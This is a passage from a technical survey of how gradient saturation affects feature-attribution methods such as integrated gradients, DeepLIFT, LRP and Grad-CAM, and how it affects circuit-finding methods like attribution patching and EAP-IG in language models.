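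| LRP | Zero for openings with equally many a's and b's | Misses the first symbol of each pair | Last symbol only | Finds the right bracket |

Only some of these failures come from saturation. In the counting task, the saliency scores for "a" and "b" at each position are exact opposites, and Hao's procedure adds them, so they cancel. The bracket network clearly does saturate, because it multiplies a pre-activation by a very large constant before tanh, which makes every gradient vanish. LRP avoids this problem because it uses each input's share of the pre-activation, and multiplying all the inputs by the same constant leaves the shares unchanged.

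Hao also tested the heat maps for the subsequence task by repeatedly deleting the highest-scoring symbol until no listed pair remained. On the counter network, the best possible order removes 42.7% of the string on average. Integrated gradients removed 47.5%, occlusion 61.8%, LRP 64.3% and gradient times input 65.7%. Saliency removed 97.8%, slightly more than the 96.1% for random deletion. On the automaton network, only occlusion, at 52.6%, did clearly better than random deletion.

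To isolate saturation, Hao varied a parameter u in the counter network for subsequences. The amount added to a counter is v = tanh(u), so a larger u pushes the unit further into the flat part of tanh without changing how the network classifies any string. For the string "accb", the score for "contains a pair" was 0.761 at u = 4 and 0.762 at u = 8. Gradient times input still highlighted the b at u = 4, but its heat map was blank at u = 8, where the slope of tanh is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. Integrated gradients gave nonzero attribution scores even at u = 64.

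In a second experiment, Hao varied how far the gates were open in the counting network. An ideal gate has the value 1, which a sigmoid can only approach, so Hao set the gates to σ(m) and raised m from 4 to 12. The test used 1,000 random strings, each beginning with a stretch of equally many a's and b's. In this table, "blank" means that LRP gave that stretch a score of zero.

| m | Gate value σ(m) | Average cell value when the count is zero | Accuracy (%) | Blank (%) |
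|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.00874 | 90.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.00348 | 96.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.00132 | 99.8 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 0.999 | −0.000491 | 100.0 | 22.0 |
| 8 | 1.000 | −0.000181 | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| 9 | 1.000 | −0.0000668 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| 10 | 1.000 | −0.0000246 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| 11 | 1.000 | −0.00000905 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| 12 | 1.000 | −0.00000333 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

As m increases from 4 to 7, the network becomes more accurate, but LRP produces more blank explanations. Beyond m = 7, accuracy cannot improve, yet the share of blank explanations rises from 22% to almost 100%. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well a method explains them.

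Saturation indirectly causes the blanks in this experiment. At m = 4, the cell keeps only 98.2% of its value at each step, so the count leaks and never returns exactly to zero. The leak causes wrong answers, but it also leaves a small activation through which LRP can pass relevance. When the gates saturate, the leak stops and the a's and b's cancel almost exactly, so LRP has almost no relevance to distribute. Gradient times input handles the counting task correctly because the slope of tanh is steepest when the cell is zero.

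Hao's standard setting for the counting and subsequence counters was m = 50, far more extreme than one would expect from training, and the tasks involve at most four letters. The experiments show that saturation alone can erase an explanation without changing the network's answers, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

### Explaining a logit or a probability

In a classifier, the analyst also has to choose which output to differentiate. The original Grad-CAM uses the logit, but Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found implementations that use the probability. They derive the gradient of a probability p from the gradients of all the logits. Rearranged, it reads:

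∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · (∂z/∂x − weighted average of the other logits' gradients)

Here z is the logit of the class in question, and each other class is weighted by its share of the remaining probability. The part in brackets is the gradient of the margin, which is the class's lead over all the other classes combined. The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of softmax, and it vanishes as p approaches 1.

This factor is the same for every feature of a given input, so it makes the heat map fainter without changing its pattern. Dividing the map by its maximum value makes the pattern visible again, unless rounding has changed it. If the computer rounds p to exactly 1, the class's own logit drops out of the sum while the tiny terms for the other classes remain, so the scaled heat map shows only evidence about those other classes.

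Using the gradient of the logit instead of the probability avoids the factor that shrinks under saturation, but a feature that raises every logit equally can then dominate the heat map despite having no effect on the prediction. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. If that amount depends on the input, it still changes the logits' gradients.

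Lerma and Lucas (2024), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this with VGG19. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. The network's predictions stayed exactly the same. In a photograph with a soccer ball, however, the Grad-CAM map based on logits moved from the ball to the top left corner of the image, and it moved to the same corner for a picture of a dog. Maps based on probabilities did not change.

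Training would not remove such a shift, because the loss does not depend on it. Lerma and Lucas suggest that a shift could also arise by accident, in which case two equally good networks would produce different heat maps. However, they built their example deliberately and did not measure how large these shifts are in ordinary networks. They generally favour probabilities over logits as the score, but accept that Grad-CAM, which is prone to vanishing gradients, may do better with logits.

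A third option is the logarithm of the probability. Islam, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *ConvNeXt–KAN*, used it for Grad-CAM maps of a network that grades Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. They call it a "standard fix" for gradients that vanish when the probability saturates near one. Like the probability, it is unaffected by a shift common to all logits. But the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and dividing by a number close to 1 changes almost nothing:

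| Probability p | Factor for p: p(1 − p) | Factor for log p: 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Taking the logarithm of the probability keeps the gradient from vanishing for classes that the network considers unlikely, but not for confident predictions. This agrees with Lerma and Lucas's finding that Grad-CAM maps based on log-probabilities looked almost the same as maps based on probabilities.

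The brain-scan network was probably not deeply saturated. Its training targets gave the correct class a probability of at most 0.9625, where the factor for log p is still 0.04. Its Grad-CAM maps also broadly matched those from Score-CAM, a method that uses no gradients. Islam and colleagues judged both sets of maps by eye and did not test whether the highlighted regions drove the predictions.

For confident predictions, it is better to differentiate the margin than the probability p, because the margin's gradient does not contain the factor that vanishes in the formula for ∂p/∂x. A shift common to all logits also cancels in the margin. This solves the problem only at the output, since flat units deeper in the network still block the gradient.

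### When zero is the right answer

One can object that a zero gradient is not an error. A derivative describes the effect of a small change, and at x = 1 on the exponential curve a small change has almost no effect. On this view, the sensitivity axiom is the wrong test for gradients, because it compares the input with a baseline and a derivative involves no baseline.

The objection is sound for saliency maps if the analyst reads them as maps of sensitivity. It does not apply to gradient times input or LRP. Ancona and colleagues class both as global methods, which are supposed to give a feature's effect relative to a baseline. By that standard, 0.034 is wrong when the effect is 0.993. The objection also does not apply to zeros caused by rounding, where the true derivative is small but not zero.

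Even for sensitivity, the gradient does not indicate how small a change has to be for its prediction to be accurate. If x falls from 1 to 0.9 in the exponential example, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.0034 and the real drop is 0.0044. If x falls to 0.5, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.017 and the real drop is 0.075, more than four times as much.

Many inputs consist of discrete symbols, such as words, brackets or letters of DNA, and the smallest real change to them is to replace a whole symbol. Networks represent these symbols as lists of numbers, so software can compute a gradient for them, but the effect of a tiny change to a word has little practical meaning. The argument that a zero gradient is correct is therefore weak for text and DNA.

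Occlusion, which replaces or deletes a symbol, gives a meaningful score, but that score can also be zero. In Hao's string "aacb", deleting either "a" leaves the pair "ab" intact, so each "a" scores zero. Hao counts this as a failure because the output depends on there being an "a", but zero would be correct if the question were whether one particular "a" was necessary.

Ancona and colleagues found a similar split in a sigmoid network that recognises handwritten digits. They removed pixels from an image of a zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For roughly the first 20 pixels, following the occlusion ranking changed the output faster. After that, following the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect, because it included pixels that mattered little individually but a great deal together.

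## Replacing the local gradient with a difference or a path average

The gradient at an input does not measure how steep the function is between the baseline and that input. Several attribution methods therefore cover the whole interval between the two points, without changing the network. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, while DeepLIFT compares each unit's output at the two points.

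### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients in the paper that set out the sensitivity axiom. Let x be the input, x′ the baseline and F the output under study. The method moves from x′ to x in a straight line and averages the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered from the baseline to x, and the integral is the average gradient along that line. The formula resembles gradient times input, but it uses the average gradient instead of the gradient at x, and the feature's difference from its baseline value instead of the value itself.

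Integrated gradients satisfies completeness because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. A small step in α moves every feature a little, and the output changes by the sum of those movements, each multiplied by its gradient. Adding up all the steps from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the whole change in output:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The earlier one-feature examples therefore get the correct scores, 0.993 for 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1 and 0.76 for the chain of three tanh units.

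In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

With m = 1, the only point is the input itself. If the baseline is zero, the formula then reduces to gradient times input, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out, and the problem of saturation returns in full. For the exponential function at x = 1, the sum approaches the true contribution as the number of steps grows:

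| Steps m | Score for x | Share of true contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.578 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.874 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.944 | 95% |
| 300 | 0.985 | 99% |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) and adding steps if they don't. The check matters most for functions that rise steeply. For 1 − exp(−500x), 50 steps give a score of 0.0005 instead of 1, because almost all of the rise happens before the first sampled point. The same error could explain why integrated gradients was blank on Hao's bracket network, which multiplies a pre-activation by a very large constant.

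### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, needs no path. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline and records every unit's pre-activation and activation both times. In the backward pass, its rescale rule replaces the local derivative f′(z) with a ratio of differences:

multiplier = (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

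Here z⁰ is the unit's pre-activation on the baseline. The multipliers and weights combine along paths just as derivatives do in backpropagation. A feature's final score is its combined multiplier times its difference from the baseline, and the scores add up to the change in output. If z and z⁰ are almost equal, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative instead.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the ratio f(z)/z, which is DeepLIFT's multiplier in the special case where z⁰ and f(z⁰) are both zero. This is why the two methods differ on 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where LRP gave x a score of zero. As x goes from the baseline of 0 to 2, the pre-activation goes from 1 to −1 and the activation from 1 to 0, so DeepLIFT's multiplier is 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so x receives 0.5 · 2 = 1, the correct contribution.

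In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives the same scores as integrated gradients. Each pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the straight path from the baseline to the input, so the average slope of the activation function is the change in activation divided by the change in pre-activation. In deeper networks, the pre-activations of higher layers change at varying rates, and the two methods can disagree.

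DeepLIFT's scores can then depend on how a network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that have identical outputs for every input:

- Network A computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).
- Network B computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), networks A and B both return 1. Integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for A but 2 and −1 for B. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this difference as a serious fault, since training could arrive at either network by chance. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer may object less, because A and B subtract the 1 at different stages.

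### Two features that saturate together

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with a small network that computes min(x₁ + x₂, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 1), the features add up to 2 and the output is capped at 1. Both gradients are zero because a small change to either feature leaves the sum above 1. Setting either feature alone to 0 leaves the sum at 1, so the output doesn't change. But relative to a baseline of (0, 0), where the output is 0, the two features together account for the entire output of 1.

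On the straight path, both features equal α and their sum is 2α, so the output rises until α = 0.5 and then stays at 1. Each feature's gradient is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5. In DeepLIFT, the pre-activation 1 − x₁ − x₂ goes from 1 to −1 and the activation goes from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is also 0.5.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Total |
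|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one step at the endpoint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

These methods still miss some redundant evidence. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.9), x₁ stays larger than x₂, so the gradient for x₂ is zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give x₁ the full score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, although x₂ alone would produce an output of 0.9. A path average can recover an input's contribution only if the gradient for that input is nonzero somewhere on the path.

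The same thing happens with min(x₁, x₂), where both methods credit only the smaller feature. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading and propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. It approximates the Shapley value, a feature's average effect when features are added in every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the Shapley value gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

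### Hidden units and feature maps

The same averaging works for units inside the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit y as the part of the integrated gradients that passes through it:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

By the chain rule, the conductances of all units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). For example, let y = 2x, let the output be min(y, 1), and let the baseline x′ be 0. At x = 1, the output is flat, so its gradient with respect to y is zero, but the conductance of y is 1.

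Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network with 5,484 filters, the channels of its convolutional layers. For each of 100 images, they removed filters in order of conductance, starting with the highest. On average, removing 3.7 filters changed the predicted class. They also selected the highest-scoring filters for a class and trained a simple classifier on only those. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation, which uses only the gradient at the input.

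In another test, gradient times activation did better than conductance. Its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the drop in the logit when single filters were removed, against 0.79 for conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing one filter resembles taking a gradient, so the test favours the gradient method. The example of min(x₁ + x₂, 1) supports their point, because the gradient and single removals agree perfectly there even though both are wrong.

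Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A-FMI*, adapt Grad-CAM in a similar way. They run the network on the image and on a reference image, and use DeepLIFT's ratio in place of the derivative in the layers above the last convolutional layer. The resulting channel weights then multiply the difference between the two sets of feature maps:

heat map = Σₖ weightₖ · (Aᵏ for the image − Aᵏ for the reference)

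Zhang and colleagues tested the maps by adding pixels to a black image, highest-scoring first, and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. For VGG19, the area was 0.591 with A-FMI and 0.534 with Grad-CAM; for ResNet-50, it was 0.651 and 0.638. ResNet-50 has only one linear layer above the feature maps, so its Grad-CAM weights cannot saturate, and any gain must come from subtracting the reference maps.

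### Noise from the flat part of the path

Averaging the gradient along a path is supposed to work because the steep part of the path contributes most of the average. Miglani and colleagues tested this in 2020 by splitting the path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise. Left IG integrates the gradient up to that point, and Right IG integrates it over the rest of the path. The two add up to ordinary integrated gradients (IG). By completeness, the Right IG scores sum to only 10% of the change in the logit.

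Right IG was still the larger part for all three networks. Its pixel scores were sizeable but had opposite signs, so they almost cancelled when summed. They do not cancel in a heat map, which shows each pixel separately.

| Measure | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of Right IG relative to Left IG | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Faithfulness: Left IG | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
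| Faithfulness: full path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Faithfulness: Right IG | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Sensitivity to noise: Left IG | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity to noise: full path | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity to noise: Right IG | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Size is the length of the vector of pixel scores. Miglani and colleagues measured faithfulness by blanking out pixels from the highest score down, then from the lowest score up, and taking the area between the two output curves, where a larger area is better. Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the scores when they added slight noise to the image, so lower is better.

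Left IG was best on both measures, though it improved faithfulness over the full path by only 11% to 17%. Right IG's ranking still separated important from unimportant pixels to some extent. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradient along the path and, if the flat part contributes a lot, comparing the results with and without that part, rather than always cutting it.

Differentiating the probability instead of the logit can also reduce this noise, because the factor p(1 − p) that weakens a single gradient at the input also shrinks the noisy gradients late in the path. This helps only with confident predictions. Miglani and colleagues warn that it can increase the flat part's share of the attribution when the final probability is low.

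Averages over a network's internal components also suffer from flat stretches of a straight path, as *EAP-GP* (2025) reports.

### Weighting the path by the change in output

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replaced the sharp cut-off with a continuous weight. Their method, IDG, multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point:

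IDGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ · dF/dα dα

Where the output is flat, dF/dα is zero and the gradients contribute nothing, however large they are individually. Evenly spaced steps can miss much of the steep part, so Walker and colleagues first measured the output at 50 points, then distributed 50 gradient calculations along the path in proportion to how much the output rose in each interval. In one example, 31 of the 50 calculations fell in the first fifth of the path.

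They compared IDG with four other path methods on 5,000 ImageNet images, using three networks and four tests. IDG had the best score in all twelve comparisons. The insertion test adds the highest-scoring pixels to a blurred image and the deletion test removes them from the original, while both track the probability of the class. The results for ResNet-101 were:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
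|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.498 | 0.181 |
| Left IG | 0.535 | 0.148 |
| Guided IG | 0.547 | 0.155 |
| Adversarial gradient integration | 0.561 | 0.172 |
| IDG | 0.592 | 0.108 |

Part of the improvement comes from placing the steps adaptively, which the other methods in the main comparison did not do. In a separate comparison on the same network, weighting alone raised the insertion score of ordinary integrated gradients from 0.513 to 0.546, adaptive steps alone raised it to 0.532, and the two together raised it to 0.586.

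IDG's scores no longer add up to the change in output. For min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), dF/dα is 2 in the first half of the path, so each feature receives a score of 1. The total is 2, but the output rose only by 1. Walker and colleagues state that IDG keeps completeness when the output never falls along the path, yet it never falls in this example. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, derive the size of the error for any weight g(α):

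F(x) − F(x′) − sum of scores = ∫₀¹ (1 − g(α)) · dF/dα dα

In general, this error is zero only if the weight is 1 wherever the output changes. Left IG has a known shortfall of 10%, but IDG's error depends on the shape of the output curve. Doubling the output quadruples IDG's scores, because both the gradient and the weight double. IDG can therefore rank pixels, but its scores do not measure how much each contributed. If the output falls along part of the path, the weight is negative there and reverses the sign of the scores.

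Later papers have not settled on IDG's approach. Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, credited IDG with better interpretability and efficiency but did not test it. The weight they used for brain scans, e^α, is largest at the input, where saturation is usually worst, and they judged the resulting maps by eye.

Kamalov and colleagues (2026) average integrated gradients over baselines placed along the path. With evenly distributed baselines, this is equivalent to weighting each gradient by its position α on the path. They prove that the variance of the scores falls to a third if the gradient noise is independent at every point. But for a linear function the weighting also halves the scores, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows relative to the signal. For min(x₁ + x₂,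 1) at (1, 1), each feature's score drops from 0.5 to 0.125 because the weights are larger on the flat half of the path.

Researchers also disagree about where the noise arises. Miglani and colleagues measured most of it late in the path, after the output had flattened. Kamalov and colleagues describe noise that builds up early, near the baseline, but their experiments added artificial noise evenly along the path, so they cannot show where noise occurs in a trained network. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also attribute noise to the early steps, arguing that a straight path introduces fine texture at the same rate as broad shapes. If noise does arise early, a method that concentrates on the initial rise in the output will keep some of it.

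### Dependence on the baseline

A poorly chosen baseline can reintroduce the saturation problem. For min(x₁ + x₂, 1), the output is already 1 at the baseline (1, 0) and stays at 1 along the path to the input (1, 1), so integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give both features zero attribution.

Even with a sensible baseline, a feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this failure for black regions that contribute to a prediction but get no score against a black baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that with a white baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT instead concentrated their scores on the darker pixels.

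A black image is not always a neutral baseline. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) fed one to DETR, an object-detection network, and the network still returned boxes and class scores. Attributions measured from this baseline explain only how the output differs from those boxes and scores.

Defenders reply that this dependence on the baseline is unavoidable. Cui and Fan liken a contribution to the speed of a car, which people measure relative to the road even when they don't mention the road. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the point with the product x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients explains the change from (0, 0) and gives each feature 0.5. With (1, 0), it explains the change from (1, 0) instead and gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, which is correct because only x₂ changed.

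This reply justifies using a baseline, but not any particular one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that contains no signal and whose output is near zero. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used the average frequency of each letter, or shuffled the sequence several times and averaged the results. Another common method, expected gradients, averages over baselines drawn from the training data. This reduces the problem of black pixels, but the scores are then relative to a typical image rather than to an absence of evidence.

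### Dependence on the path

Many paths connect the same two points, and all of them satisfy completeness. For min(x₁ + x₂, 1), a path that raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ gives all the credit to x₁, while the reverse order gives it all to x₂.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that no other single path always treats interchangeable features equally. Sarpong and Commey add that other sets of axioms also lead to the straight line, but that each set limits in advance the kinds of method considered. Kim and colleagues note that none of these axioms guarantees that the scores reflect what the network relies on.

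The straight line can also pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data. A dimmed photograph is still a plausible photograph, but a point halfway between a word's vector and zero usually represents no word. The network's gradients there may be erratic because training never shaped its behaviour at such points.

Three kinds of alternative path address this problem or the noise that goes with it:

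- Guided IG changes the features with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions where the output is erratic. It has to choose the next features at every step.
- Manifold methods keep the path close to realistic images, but they need a separately trained generative model.
- Kim and colleagues split the difference between image and baseline into components by singular value decomposition, a standard way of ordering patterns by strength. Strong components, usually broad shapes, enter the path before weak ones, usually fine texture.

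Kim and colleagues' method computes all its intermediate images from one decomposition, so it takes little more computation than ordinary integrated gradients. It also keeps completeness, because it changes the path without weighting the gradients. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better scores than existing path methods, but they stress that their argument for the path is about image reconstruction and does not prove that the explanations are faithful.

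Several arguments can be made for the straight path, but none shows that a gradient from an unrealistic input helps to explain a realistic one. One is that completeness holds whether or not the intermediate inputs are realistic, because the scores describe the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues also argue that the alternatives may be worse, since Shapley methods mix features from the input with features from the baseline, and some of these mixtures may look even less like training data. For text, they defend the all-zero baseline on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

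### Cost

A path average multiplies the cost of a gradient by the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues timed several methods on the same hardware, using 100 steps for integrated gradients:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 |
| Single gradient | 0.04 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.07 |
| A-FMI | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.59 |
| RISE, which covers random regions | 10.8 |

The computation adds up in fields with large inputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes tissue scans so large that analysts divide them into tiles, apply integrated gradients to each tile and combine the results. The review warns that using too few steps leaves the integration incomplete and makes the results sensitive to differences in staining and scanners.

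Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the calculations at different steps are independent, so a computer can run many of them at once. For a smooth function, the error of a sum over m evenly spaced points shrinks as 1/m, as Kamalov and colleagues note, but only as 1/√m if the points are chosen at random. DeepLIFT avoids most of this computation by using only the two ends of the path, but its scores can then depend on how the network implements its function.

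## Saturation when tracing circuits in language models

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT mostly score a network's input features. Researchers who study language models also want to know which internal components produce a given behaviour, so they look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to carry out one task. The components are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers, and sometimes single neurons. The fast methods for finding a circuit rank candidates by gradients, so saturation can cause them to rank an essential component too low.

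### Activation patching and its estimate

A common test task is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads text such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A second prompt replaces the repeated "John" with a third name, so "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. Researchers measure the model's preference as M, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

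Activation patching gives the exact effect of a component. The researcher reruns the first prompt with the component's activation n replaced by n′, its value from the second prompt, and measures the change in M. If M drops sharply, the component helps the model pick "Mary". Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each component by estimating the change as (n′ − n) · ∂M/∂n, the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around n.

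Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect size and then apply activation patching from the top of the list down. This catches components that the estimate overrates but misses those it underrates, because they sit too far down the list to be tested. Saturation causes the estimate to underrate components.

Circuit studies often score the connections, called edges, instead of the components. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 of them by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of an edge from component u to component v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input. The researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit and tests its faithfulness by giving every other edge its value from the second prompt:

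faithfulness = (M with only the circuit intact − M on the second prompt) / (M on the first prompt − M on the second prompt)

A circuit that preserves the whole behaviour scores 1.

### An attention head with two keys

In an attention head, each token has a query vector and a key vector. One token's score for another is the dot product of its own query and the other token's key. If a token can attend to only two tokens, softmax gives one of them a weight of σ(d), where d is that token's score minus the other's. At d = 8, the weight is 0.9997 and its derivative with respect to d is about 0.0003.

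Suppose patching the query reverses the lead, from 8 to −8. The weight on the first token falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003, so the head now attends almost entirely to the other token. The linear estimate of this change is −16 × 0.000335, about −0.005, while the true change is −0.9993. Attribution patching therefore recovers only about 0.5% of the effect. The same happens if the patch changes a key.

Taking the gradient from the second prompt's run would not help, because the curve is just as flat at d = −8. If the patch only reduced d to 0, the gradient there would be large but equally misleading. Multiplying the slope of 0.25 by the change of 8 in d gives an estimate of 2, but the weight really changes by 0.5 and can never change by more than 1.

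Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimated ranks for components of Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, with their true ranks. Many of the components that the method badly underrated were keys and queries. Patching many of these keys and queries changed an attention weight considerably, as one would expect if saturation were the cause.

Saturated attention matters less when a patch hardly changes the attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives that a small weight α becomes large only after its score has moved by about log(1/α), which is 8 for the neglected token in the example. In the paper's experiments that patched whole internal states, holding the attention weights fixed preserved 90% of the effect, so most of it did not depend on the weights changing.

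### Recomputing the softmax

AtP\*, the corrected method of Kramár and colleagues, stops using a gradient for the step that saturates. It computes the attention weights p that the patched query would produce and applies the linear estimate only to the rest of the model:

effect of query ≈ Σₖ (pₖ after patching − pₖ before) · ∂M/∂pₖ

For the two-key head, the change in the weight is then exact. A query affects attention at only one position, but a key affects it at every later position, so the computation needed for a naive calculation over all keys grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues rearrange the calculation so that the computation grows with the square, as it does for attention. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes. On Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention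 components.

The correction covers only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds directly. If a component in an earlier layer works by changing that key, its score still depends on a gradient passed through the saturated softmax.

AtP\* also addresses an error unrelated to saturation. A component can raise M directly and lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% changes the estimated total to 0.01. To disrupt this cancellation, Kramár and colleagues run the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They also patch random groups of low-ranked components together, which gives a statistical bound on the size of any effect missed by the ranking.

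### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues instead adapted integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts (the vectors that represent the words), runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

score of edge = (u′ − u) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂L/∂(input of v), at the blend z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

Here z and z′ are the embeddings of the first and second prompts, and L is −M. The model recomputes every layer for each blend, so the average can include steep parts of a softmax or activation function anywhere along the route. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough.

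EAP-IG lacks the completeness of integrated gradients because its formula multiplies the average gradient by the total change in u, and u may not change at a constant rate as the embeddings do. Blending each component's own activations would avoid this problem, but the computation required would grow with the number of layers, and Hanna and colleagues found that this method performed similarly to EAP-IG.

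The path average also solves a problem with using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the metric. Researchers often measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence between the patched and original output distributions, because it suits any task. On the unpatched prompt the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. EAP then gives every edge a score of zero, even if no unit in the model is saturated. On a blended prompt the distributions differ, so the gradient is no longer zero.

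Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, looking for circuits that kept at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, and more faithful on many. Both methods found mostly the same components as earlier manual studies, so measuring overlap with known circuits did not show this difference in faithfulness. Circuits built from activation patching were sometimes better than both. EAP-IG has since become a common choice. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for example, uses it to locate the edges involved in a model's factual reasoning before editing them, and cites saturation as the reason for not using plain EAP.

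*EAP-GP* tries to avoid the flat stretches of the straight path. For one edge in the IOI task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. EAP-GP therefore lets the model determine the path. From the current activation γ, it takes a step of fixed length in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output G(γ) closer to its output with the second prompt's activation:

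next γ = γ − g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of ‖G(γ) − G(u′)‖² with respect to γ

The comparison of the three methods used GPT-2 Small with 97.5% of the edges removed. In the Greater-Than task, the model must complete a span of years with a year later than the first.

| Method | IOI faithfulness (%) | IOI time (s) | Greater-Than faithfulness (%) | Greater-Than time (s) |
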